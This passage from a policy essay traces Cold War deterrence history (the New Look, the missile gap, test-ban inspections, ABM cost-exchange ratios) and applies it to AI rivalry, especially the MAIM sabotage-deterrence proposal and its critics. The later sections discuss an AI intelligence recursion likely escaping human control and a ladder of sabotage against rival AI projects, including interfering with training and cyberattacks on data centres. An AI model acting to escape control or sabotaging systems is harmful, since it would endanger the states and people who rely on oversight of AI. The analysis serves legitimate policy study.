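William Kaufmann, a political scientist at Princeton, made an influential early case against massive retaliation in "The Requirements of Deterrence" (1954). He argued that an enemy considers whether a country would carry out its threat as well as whether it could, judging by the harm retaliation would bring on that country and by how it has behaved before. The United States had just fought a long war in Korea without using nuclear weapons, so Soviet leaders would hardly believe that it would start a nuclear war over something smaller, especially once their own bombers could reach American cities. If they tested the threat, an American president would have to choose between a humiliating retreat and a catastrophic nuclear war. Kaufmann wanted forces that could respond to a limited attack on the same scale.

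The council had already conceded much of this in NSC 162/2. It expected growing Soviet nuclear strength to weaken the deterrent against attacks on the edges of the bloc, and noted that a threat of general war becomes less usable as such a war becomes more destructive for both sides. In Indochina, for example, Communist forces defeated France in 1954, and Watson judged American strategic air power effectively useless there.

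Dulles replied that he wanted nuclear retaliation as an option, so that an attacker could not count on fighting on favourable terms. He said he had never meant to turn every local war into a world war. Radford agreed that a country able to launch only a massive atomic attack could become a prisoner of its own military posture. The policy they described was sensible, but it required forces for smaller wars, and critics concentrated on the budget because the administration was cutting those forces.

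Eisenhower instead believed that any serious clash with the Soviet Union would escalate whatever the two sides intended, so it was best to prevent the first shot by making the consequences terrifying. This argument is somewhat convincing for Berlin, where American and Soviet soldiers faced each other, but much less so for Indochina, where they did not.

General Maxwell Taylor, who succeeded Ridgway in 1955, became the policy's main opponent inside the government. He asked for a "capability to react across the entire spectrum of possible challenge" (quoted in Griffin, 2024, *Cold War Lessons for Revitalizing Deterrence*). Taylor expected that once each side could destroy the other, communist governments would turn to subversion and limited attacks. A weak response could let these grow into general war. The cuts had fallen on the Army, so Taylor had an institutional interest in making this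 argument, but Griffin observes that this did not make him wrong.

Taylor had found a real gap in the New Look, but there was no cheap way to fill it, and his remedy worked badly. He planned to fight limited wars with small nuclear weapons, which he regarded as very powerful artillery. In a 1955 exercise at Fort Polk in Louisiana, the simulated nuclear exchange would have destroyed the armies on both sides and killed most of the people in the state. A NATO exercise a year later simulated 355 nuclear weapons and nearly two million civilian casualties in West Germany. The Army also reorganised its divisions for nuclear battle, which left them short of men for ordinary fighting.

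### The price of a force that survives

In "The Delicate Balance of Terror" (1959), the RAND analyst Albert Wohlstetter argued that a country deters a surprise attack with the part of its nuclear force that would still work afterwards. Many people in the late 1950s assumed that two countries with nuclear weapons would deter each other almost automatically. Wohlstetter thought this confused having bombs with being able to use them after an attack.

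He listed the obstacles in order. The force must operate safely through years of peacetime on a budget the country can afford, and it must survive the first strike. Someone must then decide to retaliate and get the order through damaged communications. The bombers or missiles must reach enemy territory, get past its air defences and destroy their targets even if the enemy has sheltered its people. A failure at any stage wastes the money spent on all the others.

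Defensive measures can be the cheapest way to strengthen a threat of retaliation. In an invented example, a bomber costs $8 million and only one in ten would survive a surprise attack, so each surviving bomber costs $80 million. If shelters, dispersed bases and crews on constant alert double the price to $16 million but let half the bombers survive, each survivor costs $32 million. A country that counts only the bombers it owns would think the second force twice as expensive, although it provides two and a half times as many surviving bombers for the same money.

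Wohlstetter had reached a similar result in an earlier RAND study of bomber bases. Strategic Air Command, which ran the long-range bombers, had 29 bases at home and 10 overseas at the end of 1953. The overseas bases were closer to Soviet targets but also to Soviet bombers. He and his colleagues found that aircraft could destroy more targets for the same budget if they were stationed in the United States and used foreign bases only to refuel.

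The Soviet threat turned out to be weaker than many Americans feared. Grier puts the American advantage in warheads at ten to one near the end of the decade, and the Soviet jet bomber that had caused alarm in 1954 burned too much fuel to be a practical weapon. Eisenhower knew from secret spy flights that the "missile gap", a supposed Soviet lead in missiles, had little basis. A Soviet first strike was less likely to succeed than Wohlstetter's readers might have thought. His argument about cost still holds, because it concerns what a reliable force requires as the rival catches up. The United States later bought such a force, with long-range missiles in underground silos and on submarines.

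### Did it work?

Historians sympathetic to Eisenhower think the policy worked. *A New Look for National Security* quotes one who defines Eisenhower's goal as the greatest possible deterrence at the lowest possible cost, and who concludes that the policy appears to have achieved it. Spending fell as a share of the economy without weakening the United States relative to the Soviet Union. In *Waging Peace*, Richard Immerman and Robert Bowie, who had served on the National Security Council's planning staff, go further and credit Eisenhower with shaping a strategy that lasted three decades and contributed to the end of the Cold War.

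Allowing for Korea, the budget supports the claim about cost. The claim about deterrence is harder to test. The Soviet Union did not attack Western Europe, but it may have had no plan to, even without the American threat. In 1953 the council judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to start a general war before mid-1955, and its reasons included Stalin's recent death and unrest in Eastern Europe as well as American retaliation.

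The policy had also been changing inside the administration. The journalist Evan Thomas, whom Grier cites, finds something close to flexible response in the secret policy papers of 1955 and 1956. Under one of these, *NSC 5602/1, "Basic National Security Policy"* (reproduced in Wellerstein, 2020), the president would decide whether to use nuclear weapons in anything short of general war. Eisenhower accepted the new doctrine without paying for the larger army it implied.

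President John F. Kennedy took up Taylor's phrase "flexible response" in 1961. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, wanted stronger conventional forces so that NATO could answer a limited Soviet attack without nuclear weapons. He also wanted a range of smaller nuclear options in case NATO did have to use nuclear weapons. The Joint Chiefs warned him in April 1961 that they lacked the means to fight a controlled nuclear war with pauses for negotiation.

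European allies had almost the opposite objection to Kaufmann's. They feared that a promise to fight a conventional attack with conventional weapons would make such an attack more tempting. They also liked the old policy because it was cheap. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence secretary, said that Europeans believed nuclear weapons gave them "deterrence on the cheap". NATO formally adopted flexible response only in late 1967, in terms vague enough that Americans could stress the flexibility and Europeans could stress the nuclear threat.

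### The third offset

Half a century later, the Pentagon returned to the New Look as a model. *The Third Offset Strategy* (Kantz, 2016) recounts how Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel ordered work on a "third offset strategy" on 3 September 2014. An offset uses better technology to make up for a rival's larger numbers. Officials counted Eisenhower's nuclear weapons as the first, and the stealth aircraft and precision-guided weapons of the 1970s and 1980s as the second. Rivals were now copying those weapons, and the Pentagon looked to AI and robotics to restore the American lead.

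Robert Work, the deputy defence secretary who led the effort, thought the first offset had provided credible deterrence "without question" and had let Eisenhower spend less than planned. Robert Martinage, a former navy official, was more cautious and thought nuclear weapons had been a cost-effective backstop for outnumbered conventional forces but could not replace them.

The comparison has limits. Eisenhower's offset was a threat of punishment, whereas Work's was mainly meant to help conventional forces defeat an attack, which is deterrence by denial. AI also did not give the United States a lead close to its early one in nuclear weapons, and Grier doubted that the country would ever again have so large a technological advantage. Drone swarms also have to be where the fighting is, so protecting ten regions with them costs more than protecting one.

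The name "third offset" disappeared after the change of administration in 2017, but much of the programme continued. Robert Work set up Project Maven that April to analyse drone video with AI. The public summary of the 2018 National Defense Strategy omitted the name but still listed AI and autonomous systems as investment priorities. In 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous weapons within two years, and again gave China's greater numbers as the reason.

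## Nuclear history: spy satellites, test-ban inspections and missile defence

A government that relies on retaliation, as the United States did under the New Look, still needs to know how many weapons its rival is building. In the late 1950s American officials could only guess at the number, and they greatly overestimated it.

### The missile gap

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) can carry a nuclear warhead between continents in about half an hour, which might leave bombers too little time to take off. The 1959 National Intelligence Estimate, which pooled the judgements of American intelligence agencies, projected that the Soviet Union would have 35 ICBMs on launchers in mid-1960 and between 140 and 200 a year later.

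The U-2, a high-flying spy plane, had photographed parts of the Soviet Union since 1956 and had undercut an earlier scare about a "bomber gap". But each flight covered only a strip of the country, and flights over Soviet territory ended in May 1960, when air defences shot down a U-2. Corona satellites, which photographed broad areas and sent their film back to Earth, operated from that August until May 1972, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents.

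Some analysts doubted the forecasts before Corona flew. In April 1960 a working group of military and intelligence officers reported that the test range at Tyuratam was the only Soviet ICBM site in operation. This contradicted the official estimate, so the agencies set up a permanent group to examine every suspected site. By September 1961 they had enough evidence for what they called a "sharp downward revision". The new figures are in *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), which the State Department's Office of the Historian has published.

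| Estimate | Soviet ICBMs or launchers in 1961 | Launchers in mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Joint estimate for 1959 | 140–200 | – |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | about 50 | about 250 |

An ICBM base was hard to hide. Analysts had identified three under construction, with railway spurs to supply them, and counted eight launchers in four pairs at the most advanced. They judged that a base took about two years to build, so they could forecast the number of launchers from the number of bases begun. If six bases were under construction and two more were begun by the end of the year, those eight bases, with eight launchers each, would raise an existing force of 10 to about 75 by mid-1963. The upper figure of 125 assumes twelve bases and an existing force of 25. Photographs of empty ground also eliminated many suspected sites.

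According to a CIA essay on the missile gap, spies and intercepted communications, as well as satellites, helped to close the gap in information. The new evidence lowered some estimates, but it strongly supported the agencies' figure of 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of which could reach Europe.

The head of Air Force intelligence justified his higher figure partly by arguing that the Soviet Union's aggressive foreign policy pointed to a large missile force. Soviet leaders had encouraged this inference with propaganda about their missile strength.

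The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, drawing on a memoir by the former RAND analyst Daniel Ellsberg, gives a much lower figure. It reports that the 1961 estimate counted exactly four Soviet ICBMs, all at Plesetsk, against about 40 American ones. The published text of the September estimate does not contain that total. It says that Plesetsk might have as few as two launchers, or four or more, and that there might be other bases that nobody had found. Even with 25 launchers, the Soviet Union would have been behind the United States.

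### How far spending fell

Most of the US missile build-up came after satellite photographs had shown that there was no missile gap. The United States had about 40 ICBMs in 1961. By 1964, Pentagon analysts were planning for about 1,000 Minuteman missiles, a newer type of ICBM, and 41 missile submarines.

The Soviet force grew, as the agencies had expected. In a later estimate, also published by the Office of the Historian, they put it at 205 to 235 launchers in mid-1964 and 250 to 350 a year later. Satellite images can show how many launchers exist, but not how many more a government intends to build. McNamara, still defence secretary, made this point in a September 1967 speech. He said the United States had insured itself in 1961 against what the Soviet Union was able to build, and would have needed a smaller arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans.

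According to Department of Defense figures, McNamara recommended cutting spending on strategic forces from $6.4 billion in fiscal 1966 to $4.5 billion in fiscal 1971, or 29 percent, while the armed services proposed increasing it to $11.3 billion. Over the five years from 1967, he recommended a total of $27.3 billion and they wanted $50.5 billion.

Satellites explain only part of that difference, because the services tend to ask for more than they get and the country had already paid for many of its missiles. But if better knowledge accounted for even a tenth of the $23.2 billion, it saved $2.3 billion in five years, and a reconnaissance programme that cost less than that would have paid for itself.

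In 1967 President Lyndon Johnson said that satellite reconnaissance was worth ten times what the country had spent on space, and suggested that it had spared Americans unnecessary fears. The country had by then spent tens of billions of dollars on space, so ten times that would be more than the services had requested for strategic forces over five years. His claim is plausible only if it includes the value of helping to prevent crises or wars.

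The case for monitoring is still strong, because ignorance had hurt both sides. In January 1963, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Need to Know* reported a belief among specialists on the Soviet Union that any American "overbuilding" worked to Moscow's disadvantage. Soviet leaders had hidden a small force and boasted of a large one, which gave the United States a reason to build more.

Photographs were less useful when the purpose of a site was unclear. In August 1964 a satellite took detailed pictures of new Soviet launch sites, part of what Americans called the Tallinn system. Manteuffel, in *An enigma behind the curtain*, recounts that analysts could see buildings, roads and fences but could not tell whether the missiles were meant to shoot at aircraft or at other missiles. The difference mattered because a Soviet missile defence would have weakened the American threat of retaliation.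 The Pentagon also planned for dangers beyond those in the intelligence estimates, partly because it worried that the Soviet Union might copy recent American advances, and better pictures of Soviet bases could not remove that worry.

### Three inspections or seven

Satellites could observe a country without its permission, but verifying a ban on all nuclear tests required its consent to on-site inspections, because seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. As Daley recounts, the two governments also disagreed about procedures and treaty language, and they never concluded a comprehensive ban. The treaty they signed later that year prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It did not cover underground tests,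 where verification required inspectors, and both countries continued to conduct them.

Neither number came from a seismologist, and science could not have settled the question. Suppose, for example, instruments record 40 tremors of doubtful origin a year and inspectors choose at random which to investigate.

| Secret tests a year | Chance that three inspections find at least one | Chance that seven do |
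|---|---|---|
| One | 7.5% | 17.5% |
| Five | 34% | 64% |

A government that thinks a single secret test could be decisive would not be satisfied with seven inspections. One that fears a long series of tests might accept three, particularly if getting caught would have serious consequences for the cheater. In Gan's model of an AI pause, a 32 percent chance of timely detection was enough to make cheating not worth the risk.

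Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, on which Daley relies, treats "adequate" verification as a political judgement for this reason. Science narrows the range of reasonable answers, because instruments have known limits and cheating has drawbacks. Politicians then decide how much of the remaining risk to accept, and they can emphasise or play down that risk to suit their position. For example, a country could muffle a nuclear test by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Opponents of a test ban stressed how well this might work, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig such a cavity and keep it secret. Both sides had technical arguments, but neither side's standard for verification followed from the science alone.

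Better instruments would have made a compromise easier. If better seismographs had cut the number of doubtful tremors in the example from 40 to 10, three inspections would have had a 30 percent chance of finding a single secret test, compared with 17.5 percent for seven inspections among 40 tremors. The international Group of Scientific Experts later worked on this problem for two decades. Its members developed and tested methods together while governments still disagreed about a ban, and the verification system of the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty includes some of their concepts. Their work made a ban easier to verify but did not make governments want one, and the treaty has still not entered into force.

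### What one more missile costs the defender

By mid-1961 the United States had spent about $2.4 billion on missile defence, according to the Director of Defense Research and Engineering's *Assessment of Ballistic Missile Defense Program* (1961). The same Pentagon office then commissioned *Damage Limiting* (Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1964), a study of what a full defence could achieve by 1970. This defence combined shelters with weapons that could shoot down missiles and bombers. The study assumed that Soviet planners would know where the defences were and aim each missile where it did the most damage.

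A reliable Soviet missile would cost about $25 million. To cancel the effect of one more missile, the United States would have to spend $80 million if it wanted half its industry to survive, $140 million for 60 percent, $260 million for 70 percent and $500 million for 80 percent. These are cost-exchange ratios of 3.2 to 20.

The interceptors cost only $1.25 million each, but each defended area also needed a $400 million radar installation. A missile aimed at a defended area could release ten extra objects for the defence to deal with, and the attacker could also target undefended cities instead. As the defender protected more places, each new one contained less industry but needed an equally expensive radar.

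American missiles could lower the ratio by destroying Soviet missiles before launch. The United States could not target 250 of the Soviet missiles, but for each additional one the ratio fell to about 0.9 at survival levels between 50 and 70 percent. The analysts had assumed three Soviet missiles at each site. With one missile per site, the ratio rose to between 1.8 and 3, so the Soviet Union could undo much of the advantage by spreading its missiles out. It also had reason to fear this defence, because the United States could use the same missiles in a first strike.

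Glenn Kent, an Air Force general, directed a larger study that September, *A Summary Study of Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces* (Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1964). It concluded that the United States could maintain a significant ability to limit damage "within reasonable costs".

Kent (2008) recalls in *Thinking About America's Defense* that McNamara drew the opposite conclusion. McNamara called it a race that the United States would probably not win and should avoid. Critics would point out that even if 70 percent of Americans survived, some 60 million would be dead. He suggested negotiating a treaty to restrict nationwide defences, which might prepare the way for limits on offensive weapons.

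The numbers behind this decision are uncertain. The published ratios were 0.8 for 70 percent survival and 1.7 for 90 percent. Kent writes that McNamara saw ratios of about 2 and 6, revised because the published ones used the official rouble exchange rate, which made Soviet missiles look too expensive. That is hard to reconcile with the September study's statement that Soviet weapons were priced as if American manufacturers had made them. The higher ratios therefore rest on Kent's memory more than 40 years later.

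Some of the Pentagon's advisers disagreed with McNamara. A task force of the Defense Science Board (1966) feared that a Soviet missile defence would leave Americans unsure whether they could retaliate, while Soviet leaders knew they could destroy undefended American cities. It argued that an American defence would restore the balance by making both sides uncertain. In his 1967 speech McNamara answered that the Soviet Union would respond to a heavy defence by adding missiles, and both countries would pay more without being safer. But he also announced a lighter defence, mainly against China, in the same speech.

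### The ABM Treaty and Nitze's test

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 turned McNamara's idea into law. It prohibited nationwide missile defences and allowed each country two sites, with up to 100 interceptors at each. The two governments reduced this to one site per country in 1974. A companion agreement froze the number of offensive missile launchers. Each country used its own satellites to check the other's compliance and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites, so neither had to let inspectors into its bases.

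The treaty also restricted radars, which are large, slow to build and easy to see from above. Kent calculated in 1991 how much they can matter. Suppose 1,000 warheads approach 1,000 targets and the defender has 200 interceptors that each work 70 percent of the time, enough to destroy 140 warheads. If the defender doesn't know where each warhead is going, it saves 14 percent of the targets' total value. If a forward radar shows where each one is going, the defender can protect the 200 most valuable targets, which hold nearly 45 percent of the total value, and save about 32 percent. Without the radar, it would need roughly 450 interceptors to do as well.

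The treaty deliberately left both populations exposed to retaliation, which is called mutual vulnerability. Neither government was ever fully content with this. In 1983 President Ronald Reagan began a large research programme on missile defence, and in 1985 his arms-control adviser Paul Nitze set out the conditions for deploying it. The defences would have to survive an attack on themselves, and adding more defence would have to cost less than the extra offence the other side needed to overcome it. The second condition requires the cost-exchange ratio of defence to offence to be below 1 at the margin, that is, for the next unit of defence rather than the whole system.

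According to the January 1964 study, 100 reliable Soviet missiles aimed at cities would leave half of the American population alive if the United States had no shelters or defences. With a full programme of fallout shelters, it would take 450 missiles to do the same damage. The Soviet Union would therefore need another 350 missiles, at $25 million each, to offset the shelters. The table repeats this calculation for each further step.

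| Step | Added US cost | Extra Soviet missiles needed | Their cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallout shelters | $5.8 billion | 350 | $8.75 billion | 0.7 |
| Defend 15 areas | $9.3 billion | 170 | $4.25 billion | 2.2 |
| Defend 30 areas | $8.1 billion | 150 | $3.75 billion | 2.2 |
| Defend 60 areas | $12.7 billion | 60 | $1.5 billion | 8.5 |

The shelters pass Nitze's test, but the interceptors fail it. The whole package, with a ratio of about 2, would also fail, so a government that looked only at the total might reject the shelters too. Something like this happened in the 1960s. The administration largely gave up the goal of limiting damage, and the country never built the full shelter programme.

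Even the most expensive step looks worthwhile when measured by cost per life saved. If the attack stays fixed at 400 missiles, extending the defence from 30 areas to 60 raises survival from 62 to 66 percent of 210 million people. That saves about 8.4 million lives for $12.7 billion, or roughly $1,500 each. The shelters would cost about $126 per life saved. Costlow's objection to the ratio is reasonable at these prices, but the attacker could cancel the gain from that extension for $1.5 billion. Nitze's test is therefore best for predicting whether a defence will provoke an arms race, and less useful for judging whether the defence is worth having if the rival does not respond.

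### Which of these conditions AI shares

Large data centres, like Soviet missile bases, are hard to hide. A government can therefore check claims about a rival's computing power without the rival's consent, which could prevent another false alarm like the missile gap.

Counting data centres is less informative than counting launchers, however. Each launcher could fire a known type of missile, but chips have many uses, so analysts viewing a data centre from above face the same difficulty they had with the Tallinn sites. More efficient training methods also increase what a given number of chips can do. Daley adds that models can gain new abilities by using more computing power when they answer questions, without another training run. A treaty that limited only large training runs might therefore push development into areas it didn't cover, as the 1963 treaty allowed nuclear testing to continue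 underground.

Warning time is also shorter for AI. A missile base took about two years to build, and the missiles stayed in place. A developer can copy a finished model, so inspectors who discover a forbidden training run after it ends may be unable to contain the model. Daley therefore wants monitoring during training. He also thinks two decades is too long to wait for an AI version of the Group of Scientific Experts, and proposes short rounds of testing that governments and outside scientists could begin before any treaty talks.

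The cost-exchange ratio is harder to apply to AI because software is cheap to copy. The Soviet Union had to pay about $25 million for each additional missile, but someone who steals a model can run it on another machine without paying to develop it. Defenders can also benefit, since one software patch can protect every computer that installs it. The ratio could favour either side, depending on whether attacks or patches spread faster.

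States competing in AI may also lack the mutual vulnerability on which the ABM Treaty rested. Each superpower could accept limits on defence because it expected to keep enough missiles to retaliate, whatever the other did. A state that expects a permanent lead in AI has no comparable reason to accept parity, and Daley thinks it would refuse even monitoring.

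## The argument over deterrence by sabotage of AI projects

A state that expects a permanent lead in AI might still accept limits if it thought its rivals would wreck the project meant to produce that lead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a system of deterrence in which any state that tries to dominate the others through AI can expect them to sabotage its projects. The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which two nuclear powers can each destroy the other even after suffering an attack.

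The paper is by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They predict that powerful states will sabotage a rival's bid for dominance whether or not anyone plans for it. They also argue that governments can make the resulting standoff safer through warnings, inspections and agreements. One can accept the prediction and still doubt that the standoff would be stable.

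### Why a state would attack a rival's AI project

Hendrycks and colleagues assume that states guard their relative power because they cannot count on anyone else to protect them. They think advanced AI could threaten a state in two ways, one more serious than the other. In the less serious case, a rival gains a weapon, such as a cyberattack that can disable the country's infrastructure, but nuclear deterrence survives. In the more serious case, AI finds every hidden submarine and mobile missile launcher, or makes missile defence work. No other state could then retaliate against the leading one, giving it what they call a "strategic monopoly".

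A small lead could grow into a monopoly through an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of a system that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if the copies made progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year. A rival that reached the same point six months later would be five years of ordinary progress behind.

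Hendrycks and colleagues also think that a recursion at full speed would probably escape human control. This makes it hard for the leader to reassure a rival, who is in danger whether or not the leader controls its superintelligence. A promise to use the system peacefully helps only if the leader can control it. Rivals also could not rely on the leader to be cautious. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than three chances in a million of igniting the atmosphere. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race would tolerate a risk of 10 percent or more to avoid falling behind.

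So they expect rivals to act before the project is finished, and describe a ladder of increasingly serious measures. A state would begin with espionage. It might then covertly interfere with a system's training, and after that launch open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them. The next step would be physical strikes on the same targets, which they think are probably unnecessary, and the last would be threats against targets unrelated to AI.

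They mention as precedents that Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. These cases show that fear of a rival's technology can lead people to contemplate an attack. But neither attack took place, and the Soviet Union and China both built their arsenals.

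The prediction also depends on AI projects being easy to damage. A large data centre above ground has no defence against hypersonic missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building one deep underground would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and cost several hundred billion dollars in total. The underground site would be hard to expand, spies and hackers could still get in, and rivals could attack it during the years of construction.

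Under MAIM, a state can expect an attack if any of its rivals judges its project too dangerous, so the most nervous rival determines how far the project can go. If five states watch a harmless project and each has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it too dangerous, the chance that at least one will is 41 percent.

### What would keep the standoff stable

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty because they saw that missile defences could undermine deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues want similar understandings that no one will fortify large data centres against attack. They argue that even a rumour of such fortification could convince a rival that the data centre's owner was preparing a bid for dominance.

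*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that each government explain in advance which activities would provoke which response, so that a victim does not mistake limited sabotage for the start of a war. It recommends building large data centres far from cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos, and developing better cyber capabilities so that a state need not use missiles to stop a rival's project. It also calls for governments to stop smugglers from supplying AI chips to extremist groups or reckless regimes, which might ignore the threat of sabotage.

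Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to be able to tell a project that threatens the balance of power from a data centre used only to answer customers' questions. The threat of sabotage gives a state leverage to demand inspections. One possibility is an AI inspector that examines code and records on site and reports only whether the facility is complying. That could ease the conflict between transparency and secrecy that Daley describes, but Hendrycks and colleagues call the idea speculative. They also mention an off-switch that several states would control jointly.

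The standoff would delay superintelligence while states that want its benefits work out how to verify that each other's projects are safe. It is not supposed to last for decades.

### More monitoring, and less of one kind of defence

In its simplest form, MAIM needs no treaty, because states only have to recognise that their projects are vulnerable. It does not replace an inspection system, though, because a state cannot sabotage a project it has not found, and sabotaging a harmless one could start a conflict. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore call for both espionage and cooperative inspection. The threat of sabotage may help by persuading a reluctant rival to admit inspectors.

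They also want a second monitoring system, aimed at terrorists, whom they regard as too unpredictable to deter. Sellers of advanced chips would need licences that record the buyer and any later transfer. More enforcement officers, helped by tamper-evident cameras, would check that the chips were at their recorded locations. New software could make a chip report its rough location and stop working if someone took it to the wrong country.

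The proposal's effect on defence is mixed. Hendrycks and colleagues oppose spending on fortifying a bid for superintelligence against rival states. They want more spending on protecting model weights from terrorists and on safeguards that stop people from using AI to make weapons. They are pessimistic about protecting the public after dangerous capabilities spread, because vaccines take time to develop and the operators of power grids and water systems can leave software unpatched for years. For those threats, they rely mainly on keeping the technology from people who would misuse it.

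The aims for information security conflict. Measures that keep terrorists out of a laboratory also hinder foreign intelligence agencies, and the standoff depends on what those agencies can see. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a later defence of MAIM, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) count lax security at AI companies among the reasons sabotage is feasible. They object only to hardening that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. The rival still has to judge whether a company's new security measures are meant to stop thieves or to protect a bid for dominance.

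MAIM might not reduce spending on capability either. Alongside deterrence, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states build chip factories, make drones and adopt AI throughout their armed forces and economies. The threat of sabotage applies only to the most dangerous projects, so states could keep over-investing in the rest. Eisenhower's New Look paid for nuclear forces partly by shrinking the army, but MAIM adds the cost of surveillance and sabotage to existing military budgets without a comparable saving.

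### What a rival can see

Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), doubts that the United States and China could watch each other well enough for deterrence to work. Chips and data centres are the easiest to count, but a better algorithm can matter as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that needed far less money and infrastructure than its American competitors, and a government that tracked only hardware would have underestimated DeepSeek.

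Progress may also come in bursts that are over before spies can report them. Development is spread over many companies, some with several sites. Arnold thinks American laboratories are easier to infiltrate than Chinese ones, which China's strict internal security protects, although Chinese companies reveal a good deal by publishing models. If so, the United States would be more exposed to the threat of sabotage than China.

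Espionage can make matters worse. A spy who reports on a rival's progress could also steal its methods, and the rival cannot easily tell which was the purpose. Each side has a reason to make its programme look less advanced than it is, since that lowers the risk of sabotage. A rival that discovers the deception will trust reassuring evidence less in future.

Arnold distinguishes two errors. In a false negative, a state misses a real bid for superintelligence. In a false positive, it attacks something harmless, such as a stock of chips for a national cloud service. When dangerous projects are rare, avoiding false positives matters as much as detecting the dangerous projects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one of 20 large projects is dangerous, and that an intelligence agency recognises a dangerous project 90 percent of the time and wrongly flags 10 percent of harmless ones. On average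 it will raise 0.9 correct alarms and 1.9 false ones, so about two-thirds of its alarms are false. If inspections cut the share of harmless projects wrongly flagged to 1 percent, only about one alarm in six is false.

Arnold also describes a spiral in which each side attacks first because it expects an attack. Game theory suggests one reason such a contest may not stabilize. In the table, a leader decides whether to race for superintelligence, and a rival decides whether to attack without seeing the leader's choice. The leader's payoff is listed first, and the numbers are again invented.

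| | Rival waits | Rival attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader holds back** | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| **Leader races** | 10, 0 | −1, 4 |

No pair of choices is stable. If the leader holds back, the rival prefers to wait, but the leader then prefers to race. If the leader races, the rival prefers to attack, and the leader would then do better to hold back. In the only equilibrium, both sides choose at random, with the leader racing a third of the time and the rival attacking five-sixths of the time. The rival then attacks a harmless project in 56 percent of cases, and the average payoffs are only 0.8 for the leader and 3.3 for the rival.

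If the rival can see the leader's choice before acting, it attacks a leader that races and leaves alone one that holds back. The leader therefore holds back, and both get a payoff of 5. The threat of attack is the same in both versions, but it deters the leader from racing only when the rival has good monitoring.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. (Hendrycks is also editor-in-chief of the magazine that published both Arnold's criticism and this reply.) They are right that MAIM did not create the problem, and its transparency measures would reduce it. But those measures must be working before a crisis, whereas a state can prepare to sabotage its rivals immediately and without their consent. If governments adopt the threat of sabotage first and put off the inspections, the race will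 remain unstable and they will be better equipped to attack each other's projects.

### Whether the threat would deter anyone

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND raised a different objection in a 2025 commentary on *Superintelligence Strategy*. As Hendrycks and Khoja quote them, a state loses almost as much by halting its own programme as by having rivals destroy it, because either way it has no programme. It may therefore think it has little to lose by trying. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute likewise doubts that sabotage would harm a determined state enough to deter it.

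How serious this is depends on what a state keeps if it holds back. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to a state, a bid for it costs 10, and rivals stop the bid with probability *q*. The bid's expected value is then 100(1 − *q*) − 10. A state that gets nothing from restraint will try unless *q* is above 90 percent. The table also covers cases in which a state keeps benefits worth 20 only if it holds back, and in which rivals impose a further penalty of 50 on a state whose bid they stop.

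| Value of restraint | Further penalty | Chance of sabotage needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 90% |
| 20 | 0 | 70% |
| 0 | 50 | 60% |
| 20 | 50 | 47% |

The RAND objection describes the first row of the table. Monitoring helps a state move from that row to the lower ones. It raises the chance that rivals stop a dangerous project in time, and it lets them leave medical or commercial AI alone, so a restrained state can keep those projects. The further penalty would have to come from the most escalatory actions, which carry the greatest risk of war.

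Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it does not stop a state from racing. That state would have to put money and effort into protecting its project, which would slow its research. If rivals tied their threats specifically to an intelligence recursion, the state might choose a safer method. And if it fortified its data centres and refused inspections, it would reveal its intentions, which would help others justify a stronger response. This is a weaker claim than saying that MAIM would deter racing. It also implies that the threat could increase total spending, as one side pays for protection and the other for ways around it.

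The RAND critics also called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the coercive act is the bid for total dominance, and that stopping it is self-defence. They expect international opinion to shift as officials come to understand what superintelligence could do. For now, a government that attacked a foreign data centre would have to persuade its allies that an AI system still in development had threatened its survival.

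Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give further reasons to doubt that a state would carry out a threat of sabotage. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not be enough to stop a programme, and the United States and China, which lead in AI, both have nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country starting a war over activity that looks harmless. They accept that this could change if a rival's systems were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion, and note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis.

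Hendrycks and Khoja's comparison with American action against Iran's nuclear programme is limited because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Nuclear powers could still plausibly use the lower steps of the escalation ladder against each other, since states already spy on each other and prepare cyberattacks, but these steps are also the least certain to stop a well-funded project.

### Other ways out of the race

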